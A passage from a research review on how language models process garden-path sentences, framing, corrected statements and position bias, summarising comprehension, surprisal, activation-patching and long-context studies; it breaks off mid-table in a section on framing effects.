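High reasoning effort raised GPT-5's score on garden-path sentences from 46.8% to about 88% but barely changed its average on the other structures. The largest gain, 55 points, was on the deer sentences. But GPT-5 did no better on the plain versions of those sentences than on the garden paths at either level of effort, so the gain probably doesn't reflect better recovery from a misreading. More likely, the extra reasoning led the model to check whether the sentence states what the man hunted. The chef sentences are better evidence of recovery. GPT-5 scored 65% on them at low effort and 94% at high effort, compared with 98% on their plain versions at low effort.

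Other models gained less. With reasoning switched on, Qwen-32B improved by 44 points on sentences like the one about the policeman and by 25 on sentences like the one about the chef, but it did not improve on the deer sentences. Smaller models often got worse. DeepSeek-7B lost 17 to 30 points on every garden-path type.

With reasoning, the smallest Qwen model (0.6 billion parameters) fell to 1% on the deer sentences, 6% to 14% on the other garden paths, and 6% on the banker sentences, but rose to 92% on the head-injury sentences. In the published examples, the correct answer is "no" for all the structures where its score fell this low and "yes" for the head-injury sentences. A model that answered "yes" to nearly everything would produce the same scores, so some of the harm from reasoning may be a bias towards one answer rather than a stronger commitment to the first reading. The researchers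 also ran each model only once with reasoning, but with eight differently worded prompts without it, so small differences mean little.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the newest model in these comprehension tests, and no such test appears to have been published for a model released in 2026. Because high reasoning effort already improved GPT-5's results so much, newer models probably make few errors on such sentences when they reason at length. It is harder to guess how they do with little or no reasoning.

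### Model size

Larger models did not do consistently better or worse on any of the seven structures. For the largest models without reasoning, however, the plain versions reveal a pattern that overall accuracy conceals. On sentences like the chef's, the four Llama base models scored as follows:

| Parameters | Garden path | Plain version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 32% | 34% | 2 |
| 3 billion | 37% | 43% | 6 |
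| 11 billion | 72% | 86% | 14 |
| 90 billion | 39% | 87% | 48 |

The smallest models fail on both versions, so the garden path can't lower their scores much. The largest handles the plain version well but not the garden path. At the other extreme, o3 scored 95% and 100% on the two versions, a small gap. Amouyal and colleagues say models in the middle are in a "sweet spot", where they have the same difficulties as people because they are neither too weak nor too strong.

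Cao and Schuler (2025), in *Are Larger Language Models Better at Disambiguation?*, found something similar without asking questions. They gave models sentence beginnings such as "The householder told the builder that he had arranged to pay that the bill" and sampled 50 continuations of each. "That he had arranged to pay" at first looks like what the householder said, but it has to describe the builder, as in "the builder whom he had arranged to pay". "The bill" is then the subject of a new clause and needs a verb, as in "the bill was fair". A model that keeps the first reading may treat the bill as the thing to pay and write "in two weeks", which makes the sentence ungrammatical. Across five model families, larger models produced a smaller share of grammatical continuations.

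Larger models may be treating the contradictory words as a typing error. Cao and Schuler tested this by removing "told the builder that he", which leaves "The householder had arranged to pay that the bill", a beginning with no obvious grammatical continuation. Larger models tended to continue as if the writer had typed "that" by mistake, while smaller ones tended to ignore the earlier words and start a clause with "the bill". If larger models also treat the full sentence as containing a typing error, they have detected the contradiction but kept the first reading, as a person might on the noisy-channel account.

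That would be a reasonable way to handle text with many errors, but it would also keep later evidence from correcting a reading based on a misleading opening. The finding may not extend to current models. Llama-2 was the newest family tested, all 30 sentences had the same structure, and a second test using "himself" and "herself" showed only a weak trend. Cao and Schuler note that the trend may reverse in models larger than theirs.

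### Models that see both sides, and models that keep several readings

Unlike causal models, masked models such as BERT learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, so they can use later words at every position. If early commitment comes from processing text in one direction, masked models should have less trouble with garden-path sentences.

*Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models* (Baitalik and Datta, 2026) compared causal and masked models on 100 pairs of garden-path and control sentences. At the disambiguation point, the garden path raised surprisal by an average of 3.09 in the causal models and raised the equivalent score by 1.32 in the masked models. The difference was clearest for sentences like the deer example, where the increases were 6.18 in the causal models and 2.51 in the masked models.

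The two scores are on different scales because a causal model predicts "ran" only from the words before it, while a masked model also uses "into the woods", which makes "ran" easier to predict. The comparison also covers only two versions of GPT-2 and three masked models, all of them small and dating from 2018 to 2021. Two more causal models failed the researchers' checks for faulty output. Among the masked models, RoBERTa and BERT showed clear effects on sentences like the deer example, but DeBERTa showed essentially none.

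Access to later words doesn't guarantee that a model finds the right structure. Li and colleagues extracted implied sentence structures from a larger version of RoBERTa and found that, by the end of the sentence, it had moved to the correct one in only 46% of garden-path sentences without a comma and 63% of those with one. For GPT-2, the figures were 17% without a comma and 50% with one.

A causal model might also avoid being misled by keeping several readings available until later words show which is correct. Timkey and colleagues tested whether this explains why surprisal underestimates human difficulty. Researchers can't directly set how many readings a standard language model keeps, so the team trained 20 models that build explicit sentence structures as they go. They limited each model to its $k$ most probable structures at every word, with $k$ ranging from 1 to 1,000.

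Fewer structures did produce larger garden-path effects, which peaked when the models kept roughly two to ten. When they kept only one, the structures were so poor that the models gave the disambiguating word a low probability in the control sentences too. But even the largest effects were far smaller than the human ones. In one condition, the researchers removed every correct structure, and the predicted slowdown was still too small by orders of magnitude. So the shortfall can't be due only to models keeping the correct reading available, because they gave the disambiguating word too high a probability even when they had only wrong readings.

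At GPT-2's rate of about two milliseconds of reading time per bit, the 4-bit difference mentioned earlier predicts a slowdown of about 8 milliseconds, but people slow down by over 300 milliseconds. Timkey and colleagues suggest that people perform a separate repair. They cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which surprisal accounted for the slowdown when readers kept going, but badly underestimated how often the disambiguating word made them go back and reread.

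*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) reports that further training on garden-path sentences can close the gap between a model's surprisal and human slowdowns, while the model still predicts reading times for ordinary text. But the researchers trained the model towards that result, so it doesn't show that existing models behave this way. Matching human reading times also wouldn't show that a model ends up with the right interpretation, since people slow down at "ran" and still misread the sentence.

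### From test sentences to prompts

Most of these sentences have about ten words, and the contradiction comes within a word or two of the misread phrase. A misleading frame in a prompt may come thousands of words before the text that undermines it, and may have shaped several of the model's own replies by then. Success on the deer sentence is therefore little evidence that a model can revise such a frame, and failure doesn't necessarily mean it can't, because a longer text usually offers more than one clue to the right reading.

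The sentences in these tests are misleading because of an ambiguity in English grammar, usually combined with a missing comma. The researchers weren't trying to mislead the model, and they didn't adjust the sentences in response to its answers. A yes-or-no question also can't show whether a model that has the right reading would act on it.

Some of the items may have been in the models' training data. More than half of the deer-type sentences in the earlier study by Amouyal and colleagues come from Christianson and colleagues' 2001 paper, and both the deer sentence and the one about married soldiers are stock examples. A model may recognise a garden-path sentence as a puzzle and answer accordingly, while the plain version doesn't look like a trick. This could help explain why GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5 unexpectedly scored higher on the deer-type garden paths than on their plain versions in the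 seven-structure study, by 13, 12 and 5 points.

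## Where a model keeps a reading it has abandoned

An abandoned reading could also affect what a model writes next, even on another subject and without a question about the original sentence. Psycholinguists look for such effects through priming, the tendency to reuse a recently encountered sentence structure. Ding adapted the 2006 priming experiment by van Gompel and others to 24 open-weight models, ranging from 124 million to 70 billion parameters. Because the internals of these models are accessible, Ding could also replace some of their hidden states to see which ones carried the effect.

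### Measuring what is left over

Each test puts a prime, such as the deer sentence, before the start of an unrelated sentence, such as "While the nurse washed the baby cried". The question is whether the prime makes the model more inclined to treat "the baby" as the object of "washed". Ding compared the probabilities of two strings with the same words and a comma in different places:

$$L=\log P(\text{While the nurse washed the baby,})-\log P(\text{While the nurse washed, the baby})$$

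Both probabilities are conditional on the prime. $L$ is in nats, which are like bits except that they use natural logarithms, so one extra nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

A garden-path sentence differs from its comma version in punctuation as well as in the reading it invites, and from a version with another verb in vocabulary. Ding used matched primes to cancel the differences in punctuation and vocabulary.

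| Label | Prime | Role of "the deer" |
|---|---|---|
| GP | "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" | Looks like an object until "ran" |
| CUE | "While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods" | The comma makes it a subject |
| NB | "While the man slept the deer ran into the woods" | "Slept" can't take an object |
| NC | "While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods" | "Slept" can't take an object |
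| TB | "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods" | Really is the object |

The residue, as Ding calls it, is

$$A=(L_{GP}-L_{NB})-(L_{CUE}-L_{NC})$$

Each bracket changes the verb but keeps the punctuation the same. Subtracting the second bracket removes the effect of "hunted" on later text when the comma has already prevented the misreading. The remaining effect requires both a missing comma and a verb that can take an object, which are the conditions for the garden path.

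As an invented example, suppose $L$ averages 1.5 after GP, 0.6 after NB, 0.4 after CUE and 0.2 after NC. Then $A=(1.5-0.6)-(0.4-0.2)=0.7$. Comparing the garden path only with its comma version would have given 1.1, but a missing comma adds 0.4 even in the "slept" sentences, which have no object to misread.

In the real data, $A$ averaged 0.72 nats over 22 models, which roughly doubles the odds of the object reading. It was positive in all 22 and clearly above zero in all but the 160-million-parameter Pythia. The garden path had 76% of the effect of a sentence in which the deer really is the object, which is calculated by replacing GP with TB.

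Ding chose this contrast after seeing results from two models, so the 48 sentence sets held back until the analysis was final are a better guide to its size. On those sets, the residue was again positive in all 22 models, but the median was only 0.36 nats, compared with 1.05 on the sentences from Christianson and colleagues' 2001 paper.

### Other explanations for the residue

To test whether a model merely learns from the prime that the writer leaves out commas, Ding used "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", which also lacks the comma but where "they" can't be an object. After the same correction for the verb, the garden path raised object readings by 0.47 nats more than this sentence did. About two thirds of the residue therefore depends on a noun that could have been the object. Ding attributes the rest to the expectation that "hunted" creates before any noun appears.

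The words "hunted the deer" could also have an effect regardless of the grammar around them. They appear in "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", where the deer can't be the object of "hunted". This sentence produced a median of 12% of the garden-path residue, but 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and more than half in two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. In those models, much of the effect may come from the three adjacent words rather than from a reading of the clause.

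Traces of the abandoned reading also appear in text that models write freely. When 12 models continued fragments like "While the nurse washed", they gave the verb an object 5 percentage points more often, on average, in the same comparison.

Another experiment came close to testing a frame. Ding put a sentence such as "The man had been tracking the deer since dawn" before the prime, expecting it to strengthen the object reading. Ding had decided beforehand that this counted as working only if the model predicted an object after "hunted" more strongly in over 70% of the sentence sets. It did so in 48% to 64%, depending on the model, so the experiment can't show whether an opening that favours the misreading makes it last longer.

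### A second trace that works against the first

Ding also used the same primes to measure the surprisal of "cried" after "While the nurse washed the baby". If only the old object reading remained, "cried" should be more surprising after a garden-path prime. On average it was only 0.05 nats more surprising, and the direction of the effect varied between models.

Reading a garden-path sentence also prepares a model for others like it. In 21 of the 22 models, the more surprising "ran" was in the prime, the smaller the residue at "cried". To test whether the surprise caused this, Ding changed only the words after "the deer" in each prime. More surprising continuations reduced the residue in the three tested models that had shown the relation, but made almost no difference in the two that had not. Ding calls the effect adaptation towards the resolved structure.

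Each of these traces matches one of two rival accounts of priming in people. One account holds that a structure stays active for a while after use, which predicts the residue. The other holds that people adjust their expectations in proportion to how wrong a prediction was, which predicts the adaptation. In models, a single sentence produces both effects. Ding finds the residue mainly in what a model is likely to write and the adaptation mainly in how improbable it rates the text it reads.

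The adaptation is the less secure finding. Its link to surprise appeared in only 9 of 15 models on the held-back sentences. The link didn't appear at all for sentences like "The student forgot the solution was in the back of the book", though these did leave a tiny residue (0.03 nats).

Adaptation also distorts the original comparison between garden-path and comma primes. After a garden-path prime, up to 29% of the models' completions were garden-path sentences without commas. These contain no object, so they lower the share of object completions, by 17.6 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B. Anyone who repeated the human experiment on that model without further controls would have concluded that the abandoned reading had the opposite effect. With the garden-path completions removed, all 12 models produced a higher share of object completions after garden-path primes than after comma primes.

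### Replacing the early states

The first studies of garden-path effects inside models compared hidden states. *Garden Path Traversal in GPT-2* (Jurayj, Rudman and Eickhoff, 2022) found that adding the comma changed GPT-2's states more in garden-path sentences than in sentences with an unambiguous verb. But a difference between states doesn't show that later text depends on it. Activation patching tests that directly by replacing some hidden states with those from another input and measuring how the output changes.

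Ding's procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the garden-path prime and store its states.
2. Run it on the comma version and copy the states of "the deer", which the model computed with the deer already established as a subject.
3. Run the garden-path prime again with the copied states in place at every layer, and let the model recompute its states for "ran into the woods".
4. Score the target while it attends to a mixture: states from step 3 for the words under test, and original states for all the others.
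5. Recalculate $A$ and divide it by its original value.

The copied states might also carry information about the comma, so Ding made the same replacement in the "slept" sentences and subtracted its effect. The table gives the share of the residue that remained for each of six models, along with the pooled estimate for all nine.

| Model | "The deer" replaced | "Ran into the woods" replaced |
|---|---|---|
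| Pythia-1.4B | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.28 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.01 | 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.01 | 1.89 |
| All nine, pooled | 0.37 | 1.01 |

Replacing the states of "the deer" removed most of the residue, and nearly all of it in the two largest models. Replacing the states of the later clause left the pooled effect intact. The models still used the earlier states, even though the later ones encode the right structure.

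"The deer" carries a large part of the abandoned reading, but not necessarily all of it, despite the near-zero figures for the largest models. In those models, replacing the later clause almost doubled the residue, presumably because that clause carries the adaptation, which had been reducing the residue. When Ding replaced both parts, between 0.32 and 0.67 of the effect remained. So the figure of 0.01 probably reflects some remaining influence from elsewhere, perhaps from "hunted", cancelled by the adaptation.

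A swap could also weaken the effect just by disturbing the model. To check this, Ding copied in states of "the deer" from another context that supported the object reading. In seven models, 70% to 111% of the residue remained, so the effect depends on the reading the states encode. Replacing the states only in the upper half of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Mistral-7B made no difference, so the models must draw on the lower and middle layers when processing later text.

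A simple classifier could tell from the models' internal states whether "the deer" was an object or a subject with at least 96% accuracy. But shifting those states along the classifier's direction worked better than shifting them in random directions in only three of seven models. The old reading doesn't seem to be stored in one place where an engineer could switch it off.

### Two readings at once

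Ding's account simplifies by treating "the deer" as an object until "ran" arrives. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, found signs of both readings before the word that resolves the ambiguity. They used sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that represent a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large set. Researchers can often tell what a feature responds to by looking at the text that activates it most.

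Hanna and Mueller studied Pythia-70M, a very small model, looking for features that influence how it continues a fragment like "After the politician signed the bill". Some features in the upper layers respond to objects and favour ending the clause after "bill", while others respond to subjects and favour continuing with "was". On ambiguous fragments, more than half of the features in each group were active. Turning up the subject features, turning off the object features and changing those that mark the end of a clause reversed the model's usual preference. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

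When a model like this "abandons" a reading, it shifts weight from that reading to another that was already present. Ding's results are compatible with this. The comma shifts the states of "the deer" towards the subject reading, and the patching experiments measure how that shift affects later text.

Hanna and Mueller also tested whether a model uses the same features to answer questions about a sentence as it does to continue it. Pythia-70M can't answer questions, so they used Gemma-2-2B, which answered 71% of questions about deer-type sentences correctly and 83% of those about sentences like "The guitarist knew the song was too long". If the model repaired its first reading to answer, the features that mattered for continuing the sentence should matter again. If it analysed the sentence afresh, new grammatical features should appear. No new grammatical features appeared, and the features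 that influenced the answers overlapped with those that influenced the continuations by 0.2% for the deer type and not at all for the other. Many of the features that influenced the answers simply promoted "yes", and responded in other text to phrases like "Certainly" or "Of course".

If models used separate processes to continue a sentence and to answer questions about it, that would explain why yes answers and the residue were not reliably linked in Ding's data. But the evidence for separate processes is thin, because it comes from a single 2-billion-parameter model, and Hanna and Mueller say they can't rule out a reanalysis that their method missed. Their feature sets for Pythia also reproduced its behaviour poorly, scoring 0.20 and 3.48 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match.

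### How later words use earlier states

Keeping the old states isn't a defect in itself. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B answers questions about short stories, such as one where Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. As the model processes the story, it stores a kind of address with each drink, recording which character and container the drink belongs to and the order in which they appeared. The question then produces a matching pointer, and attention uses the match to retrieve the drink.

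Patching experiments by Prakash and colleagues reveal the pointer. In a story whose answer was "coffee", they replaced the state at the last token with one from a story whose answer was "tea". When they did this between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The transplanted state evidently meant something like "the drink mentioned first", and the model looked that up in the original story. The transplant carried "tea" itself only from about layer 56. They suggest that training favours this arrangement because a causal model processes a story without access to later questions, so it helps to store information with labels and retrieve it when needed.

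The same arrangement can handle changes. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, gave four Gemma and Llama models prompts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S contains a sock, and the two boxes swap contents. The patching results suggest that a model keeps its original record of both boxes, rather than rewriting it at the swap, and applies the swap when a question arrives. Asked about Box R, it redirects the lookup to Box S's original entry and finds the sock. Three of the four models answered at least 99% of the questions correctly this way. A model can therefore answer correctly without changing its old states, provided that something redirects retrieval.

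The way a model suppresses outdated information can be crude. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that after an instruction to remove an object from a box, the models they studied mark the object's name for suppression, largely regardless of which box the instruction mentions. If the hat is in Box 3 and the prompt says to remove it from Box 0, the hat should stay where it is, but this mechanism predicts that the model will lose track of it. CodeLlama-13B made that error 84% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 49%. Cancelling the mark inside the model brought the hat back in about six out of ten cases.

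### Statements that a later sentence withdraws

A garden-path sentence suggests a reading without stating it. To test whether explicit statements also persist after a correction, Ding wrote 200 items such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." Each item ended with "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding compared the probabilities the model gave the two days. In the control, the first sentence was "The dinner is on Thursday", so "Thursday" appeared just as often but never as the day of the meeting.

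In eight of nine models, the withdrawn value gained 0.6 to 2.3 nats relative to the control, which multiplies its odds by 1.8 to 10. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the withdrawn value became less likely than in the control.

Ding then blocked attention between chosen positions to find out how "Thursday" reached the answer, and found two routes. In six models, blocking only the final position from attending to the withdrawn statement left the pull toward "Thursday" intact, but blocking all positions after the statement removed it. The words in between, including the correction, must have picked up the old value and passed it on. In Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, blocking only the final position halved or eliminated the pull, so in these models the answer drew on the withdrawn statement directly, much as later text draws on "the deer".

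Ding had predicted that replacing the statement's own states with states computed after the label "Mistake:" would weaken the pull, as it should if the original states carried it. The replacement mostly failed to weaken it, and Ding arrived at the relay explanation afterwards. That explanation fits the blocking results well, but it needs a fresh test.

A pull of this size may also leave the model's answer unchanged. If a model gives Monday 99% and Thursday 1% in the control, a pull of 1.9 nats, about what Llama-3.1-70B showed, would raise Thursday to roughly 6%, and the model would still nearly always answer Monday. Ding writes in the discussion that eight of nine models "still prefer" a value after its correction, but a difference from a control can't establish that preference.

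### When the old value wins

Wrong answers do appear when there are more updates. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly assigned new values to one variable and asked for its current value. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect on equally long prompts without reassignments. With reassignments, it made 333 errors, and 331 of them were earlier values of the same variable.

They then used dialogues about changing preferences to examine what the model retained when it made such an error. A classifier that used only the final hidden state gave the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen and 82% in Llama, even though the model had just answered with an old one. This resembles the failure in which the reading changes but the response doesn't. It's weaker evidence than a correct answer to a direct question would be, because a classifier can find information the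 model never uses.

Attention appears to be part of the cause. Of the attention Qwen gave to old and current values, the share on old values was 19 percentage points higher when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. Guo and colleagues corrected 395 of Llama-3.1-8B's 467 old-value errors by shifting attention at the final position towards the current value. Someone has to mark the current value before the method can be used, so the result is mainly evidence about where the errors arise.

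In another experiment, they replaced Pythia-160M's attention key at the latest update with one from a successful run. This corrected 93% of errors when the question came right after that update, but only 9% when the rest of the dialogue, including another mention of the old value, came first.

It's less clear whether models are especially likely to keep the first value they read. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, tested 39 models and found that in every one, earlier values disrupted recall of later values more than later values disrupted recall of earlier ones. People usually show the opposite pattern. But Guo and colleagues, using a different task, found that when models gave an outdated value, they tended to give a recent one.

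Ding tested no closed models, because the method needs exact probabilities and access to hidden states. Results from Guo and colleagues give some idea of how such models behave. When a prompt contained 256 superseded values, GPT-4o gave one of them on 32 of 36 prompts, even with brief reasoning, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model made no errors. Newer models still made many errors on much harder histories. Given logs of 2,048 dependent operations in a warehouse or a software release, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though the length limit cut off nine of Claude's responses. Both answered all 40 correctly when the prompt simply listed the final state. These errors may not come from keeping an early reading, because a model can also lose its place in a long calculation.

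## Experiments that move the same information to another place in the prompt

An opening frame may keep influencing a model because of its content or because it comes first. To separate these explanations, researchers move the same sentences to different places in the prompt. If a sentence has more effect at the start than at the end, its content alone can't explain the difference. But order can also carry meaning. People usually put a correction after the mistake, so it may be reasonable for a model to favor the later of two statements.

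### Early commitment or a preference for early text

A model might give extra weight to whatever comes first in a prompt, regardless of its content. This general preference for early text is different from committing early to a reading. Either one would make a frame most effective at the start, so comparing "frame first" with "frame last" can't show which is responsible.

Adding neutral text can distinguish between the accounts. In the opening of the bakery message, "I run a small bakery" is the frame and the complaint about a sluggish starter is the ambiguous passage. A researcher could add neutral sentences of the same length as the frame, such as "I live near a school", and ask the model what the starter is. The table shows how strongly the frame should favour dough over an engine part under each account.

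| Order | Preference for early text | Early commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Frame, neutral sentence, passage | Strongest | Strong |
| Neutral sentence, frame, passage | Weaker | Equally strong |
| Neutral sentence, passage, frame | Weakest | Weak |
| Two neutral sentences, passage | Baseline | Baseline |

Moving the frame from first to second place changes its position but keeps it before the passage. Moving it to the end puts it after the passage, so the hidden states at "starter" can no longer contain information about the bakery. If most of the drop in the frame's effect comes with the move to the end, the model probably used the frame to interpret the passage. Adding the line about the garage to every version would then test whether the frame still has an effect when the prompt contradicts it.

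A preference for recent text could hide the drop, because a frame at the end is also closest to the question. The researcher should therefore move an unambiguous fact, such as a delivery date, through the same three places and measure how well the model uses it in each. None of the experiments below includes all of these conditions, but several include some of them.

### Why position matters in a causal model

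*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed how causal attention favours early tokens regardless of their meaning. A later token can attend to the first token directly and to the tokens in between, which already carry information from it. Each layer adds more of these indirect routes.

A toy example with three tokens shows the effect. Suppose each token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it. The third token's state then draws on the three inputs in these proportions:

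| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers, attention only | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, half of each state carried over | 32% | 24% | 44% |

Wu and colleagues proved that, with attention alone and some limits on the size of the weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added. Trained models don't behave like that. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute the difference to residual connections, through which each layer adds its result to a token's existing state instead of replacing it. They describe one layer as

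$$R=(1-\lambda)I+\lambda A$$

where $A$ contains the attention shares, $I$ leaves each token as it was, and $\lambda$ is the weight of attention. The bottom row of the table uses $\lambda=1/2$. The last token now contributes most and the middle one least, which gives a U-shaped pattern.

Position encodings, which give a model information about word order, can also favour recent text. One kind subtracts a penalty $m$ from the attention score for every token of distance. In the attention-only analysis by Wu and colleagues, the most influential token after $t$ layers is roughly $t/(e^m-1)$ tokens from the end of the prompt. A larger penalty moves it closer to the end, and more layers move it towards the start.

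Herasimchyk and colleagues tested their account on ten models and three text collections. They measured how much a tiny change to each input token would alter the probability of the predicted next word, and often found a U-shape, with more influence at the start and end of the text than in the middle. On average, turning their predicted pattern into the measured one would require moving influence by 9% of the text's length, compared with 62% for the attention-only theory. The main tests used passages of only 256 tokens, and the researchers leave open whether this pattern causes errors on actual tasks.

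Adding layers may not always favour the beginning of a prompt. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Phi-2, the preference for recent words grew from layer to layer, while the preference for early words was weak and faded. The study examined each layer separately, whereas the theories add up influence across layers, so its findings may be compatible with them.

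Training also affects how models use information at different positions. Wu and colleagues' small attention-only networks developed a U-shape only when the training examples favoured both the first and last positions. *LongCrafter* (2026) trained two models on questions designed to make them locate evidence by its content. These models found the right document almost every time at all five tested positions, while the same base models trained on other data did worse when the document came later. Newer architectures could also change the pattern. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a large model that has no position encoding and uses a different mechanism in place of most of its attention layers.

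This theory doesn't address interpretation, so it predicts the same advantage for a misleading frame as for a greeting of the same length. But it does describe how a frame could persist. In most of the models that Ding tested with corrected statements, later words picked up the withdrawn value and passed it on. An early frame has more words after it that could do the same than a late one has.

### Long prompts in 2026

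In 2023, Nelson Liu and others found that models answered questions best when the relevant document was at the beginning or end of a long prompt, and worst when it was in the middle, an effect researchers call "lost in the middle". On such tests, the effect is now small in large models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed one relevant document at five positions among 20. In English, GPT-5.2's best and worst positions differed by 2.1 percentage points and DeepSeek-V4's by 2.7, compared with 6.8 for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Some gaps were larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. These models answered without a reasoning mode, and the researchers found that using one removes nearly all of the bias.

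Other tasks still produce clear position effects. *General Decision Models* (2026) hid a supporting sentence in 4,000 to 16,000 tokens of text and again found a U-shape, including in DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, put a school maths problem in the middle or at the end of up to 64,000 tokens of other material. When that material consisted of other maths problems with worked solutions, results at the longest length varied enormously:

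| Model | Correct, problem at the end | Change when moved to the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 94% | −94 points |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | −88 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | −32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | −4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% | +2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% | +2 |

Each figure is based on 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. When the surrounding problems had no solutions, the four newer models (the bottom four in the table) all lost accuracy if the problem was in the middle of the prompt, by 16 to 56 points depending on the model and prompt length. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine tested models back to within four points of their usual score.

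In the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle of the prompt matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% for problems at the end. This suggests that the models were doing more than overlooking the problem. They may have had trouble telling which problem they were supposed to answer, and one just before the response is an obvious candidate. That would be closer to misreading the task than to forgetting a fact, though the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

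Whether models favour the start or the end of a prompt also depends on the task. In *Lost at the End* (2026), which tested models on questions about images with retrieved documents, accuracy in the main comparison was 16.5 points higher when the relevant document came first rather than last. But *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) found that models relied more on whichever assertion came just before the question, and *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models generally did better when the most up-to-date source appeared later in the prompt. A study of frames therefore can't take its estimate of position preference from another task.

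### Moving one strong piece of evidence

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measured this preference through models' stated beliefs. The models read short summaries of biology experiments and estimated the probability that a hypothesis was true, such as that a drug raises the activity of a gene in a certain cell type. To test the effect of position, the researchers put one strong supporting result at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 among ten summaries. The other nine were neutral and always appeared in the same order.

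They compared the stated belief when the strong result came first with its average over the three later positions. The differences are in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change, so 1 deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26. The last column converts each difference into the belief a model would state with the strong result first if it would otherwise state 50%.

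| Model | First minus later positions, in decibans | 95% interval | Equivalent belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | 0.21 to 1.18 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 51.1% |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | 0.10 to 0.26 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to 0.23 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | 48.4% |
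| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 | 48.4% |

(Ibis0 is a version of Qwen3 that the researchers trained to give accurate probabilities. The classifier outputs a number directly instead of writing an answer.)

The effects are small, and the two frontier models, run with high reasoning effort, showed no advantage for the first position. Reasoning shifted the balance away from the first position by about half a deciban in both Qwen3 and Ibis0. The interval for Qwen3 only just excludes zero, so the evidence for this shift comes mainly from Ibis0.

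This experiment varied position and kept the wording fixed. It measures a general preference for early text, because the neutral summaries gave the models little to reinterpret in light of the strong result. The same paper has a test that pairs a result supporting the hypothesis with one opposing it, but it averages over both orders, so it can't show whether the first result has more influence. If GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 were more influenced by a frame at the start of a prompt, a general preference for early evidence would be unlikely to explain it, at least in prompts as short and orderly as these.

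### Changing the wording instead

Other experiments keep the material being judged the same and change how the prompt presents it. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, asked three small models whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it, or left it open. One instruction was neutral, and the others directed attention to support, contradiction or missing information.

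At least one of the four instructions changed the answer for 57% of pairs in SmolLM2, 35% in Mistral-7B and 24% in Qwen3-4B. The answers usually shifted in the direction of the instruction. With the contradiction instruction, Mistral recognised 45% of the real contradictions, up from 19% with the neutral one. Qwen's rate rose from 81% to 97%. But the instruction about missing information lowered Qwen's rate to 54%, as the model treated many contradictions as open questions.

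These instructions name the favoured judgment, so a model that follows them may be giving the answer the user seems to want. Kim and colleagues didn't test neutral rewordings, which might also change some answers, and they leave sentence order to future work.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) did include such a comparison in *Framing Matters*. They gave models difficult choices about moral dilemmas, medical priorities, court cases and conflicting personal obligations. They then rewrote the scenario or the options to favour the option the model had originally rejected, without changing the facts. Some versions emphasised particular values, some contrasted short-term with long-term consequences, and some described one option more vividly. The table shows how often decisions changed, with the rate for ordinary paraphrases in brackets.

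| Type of frame | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
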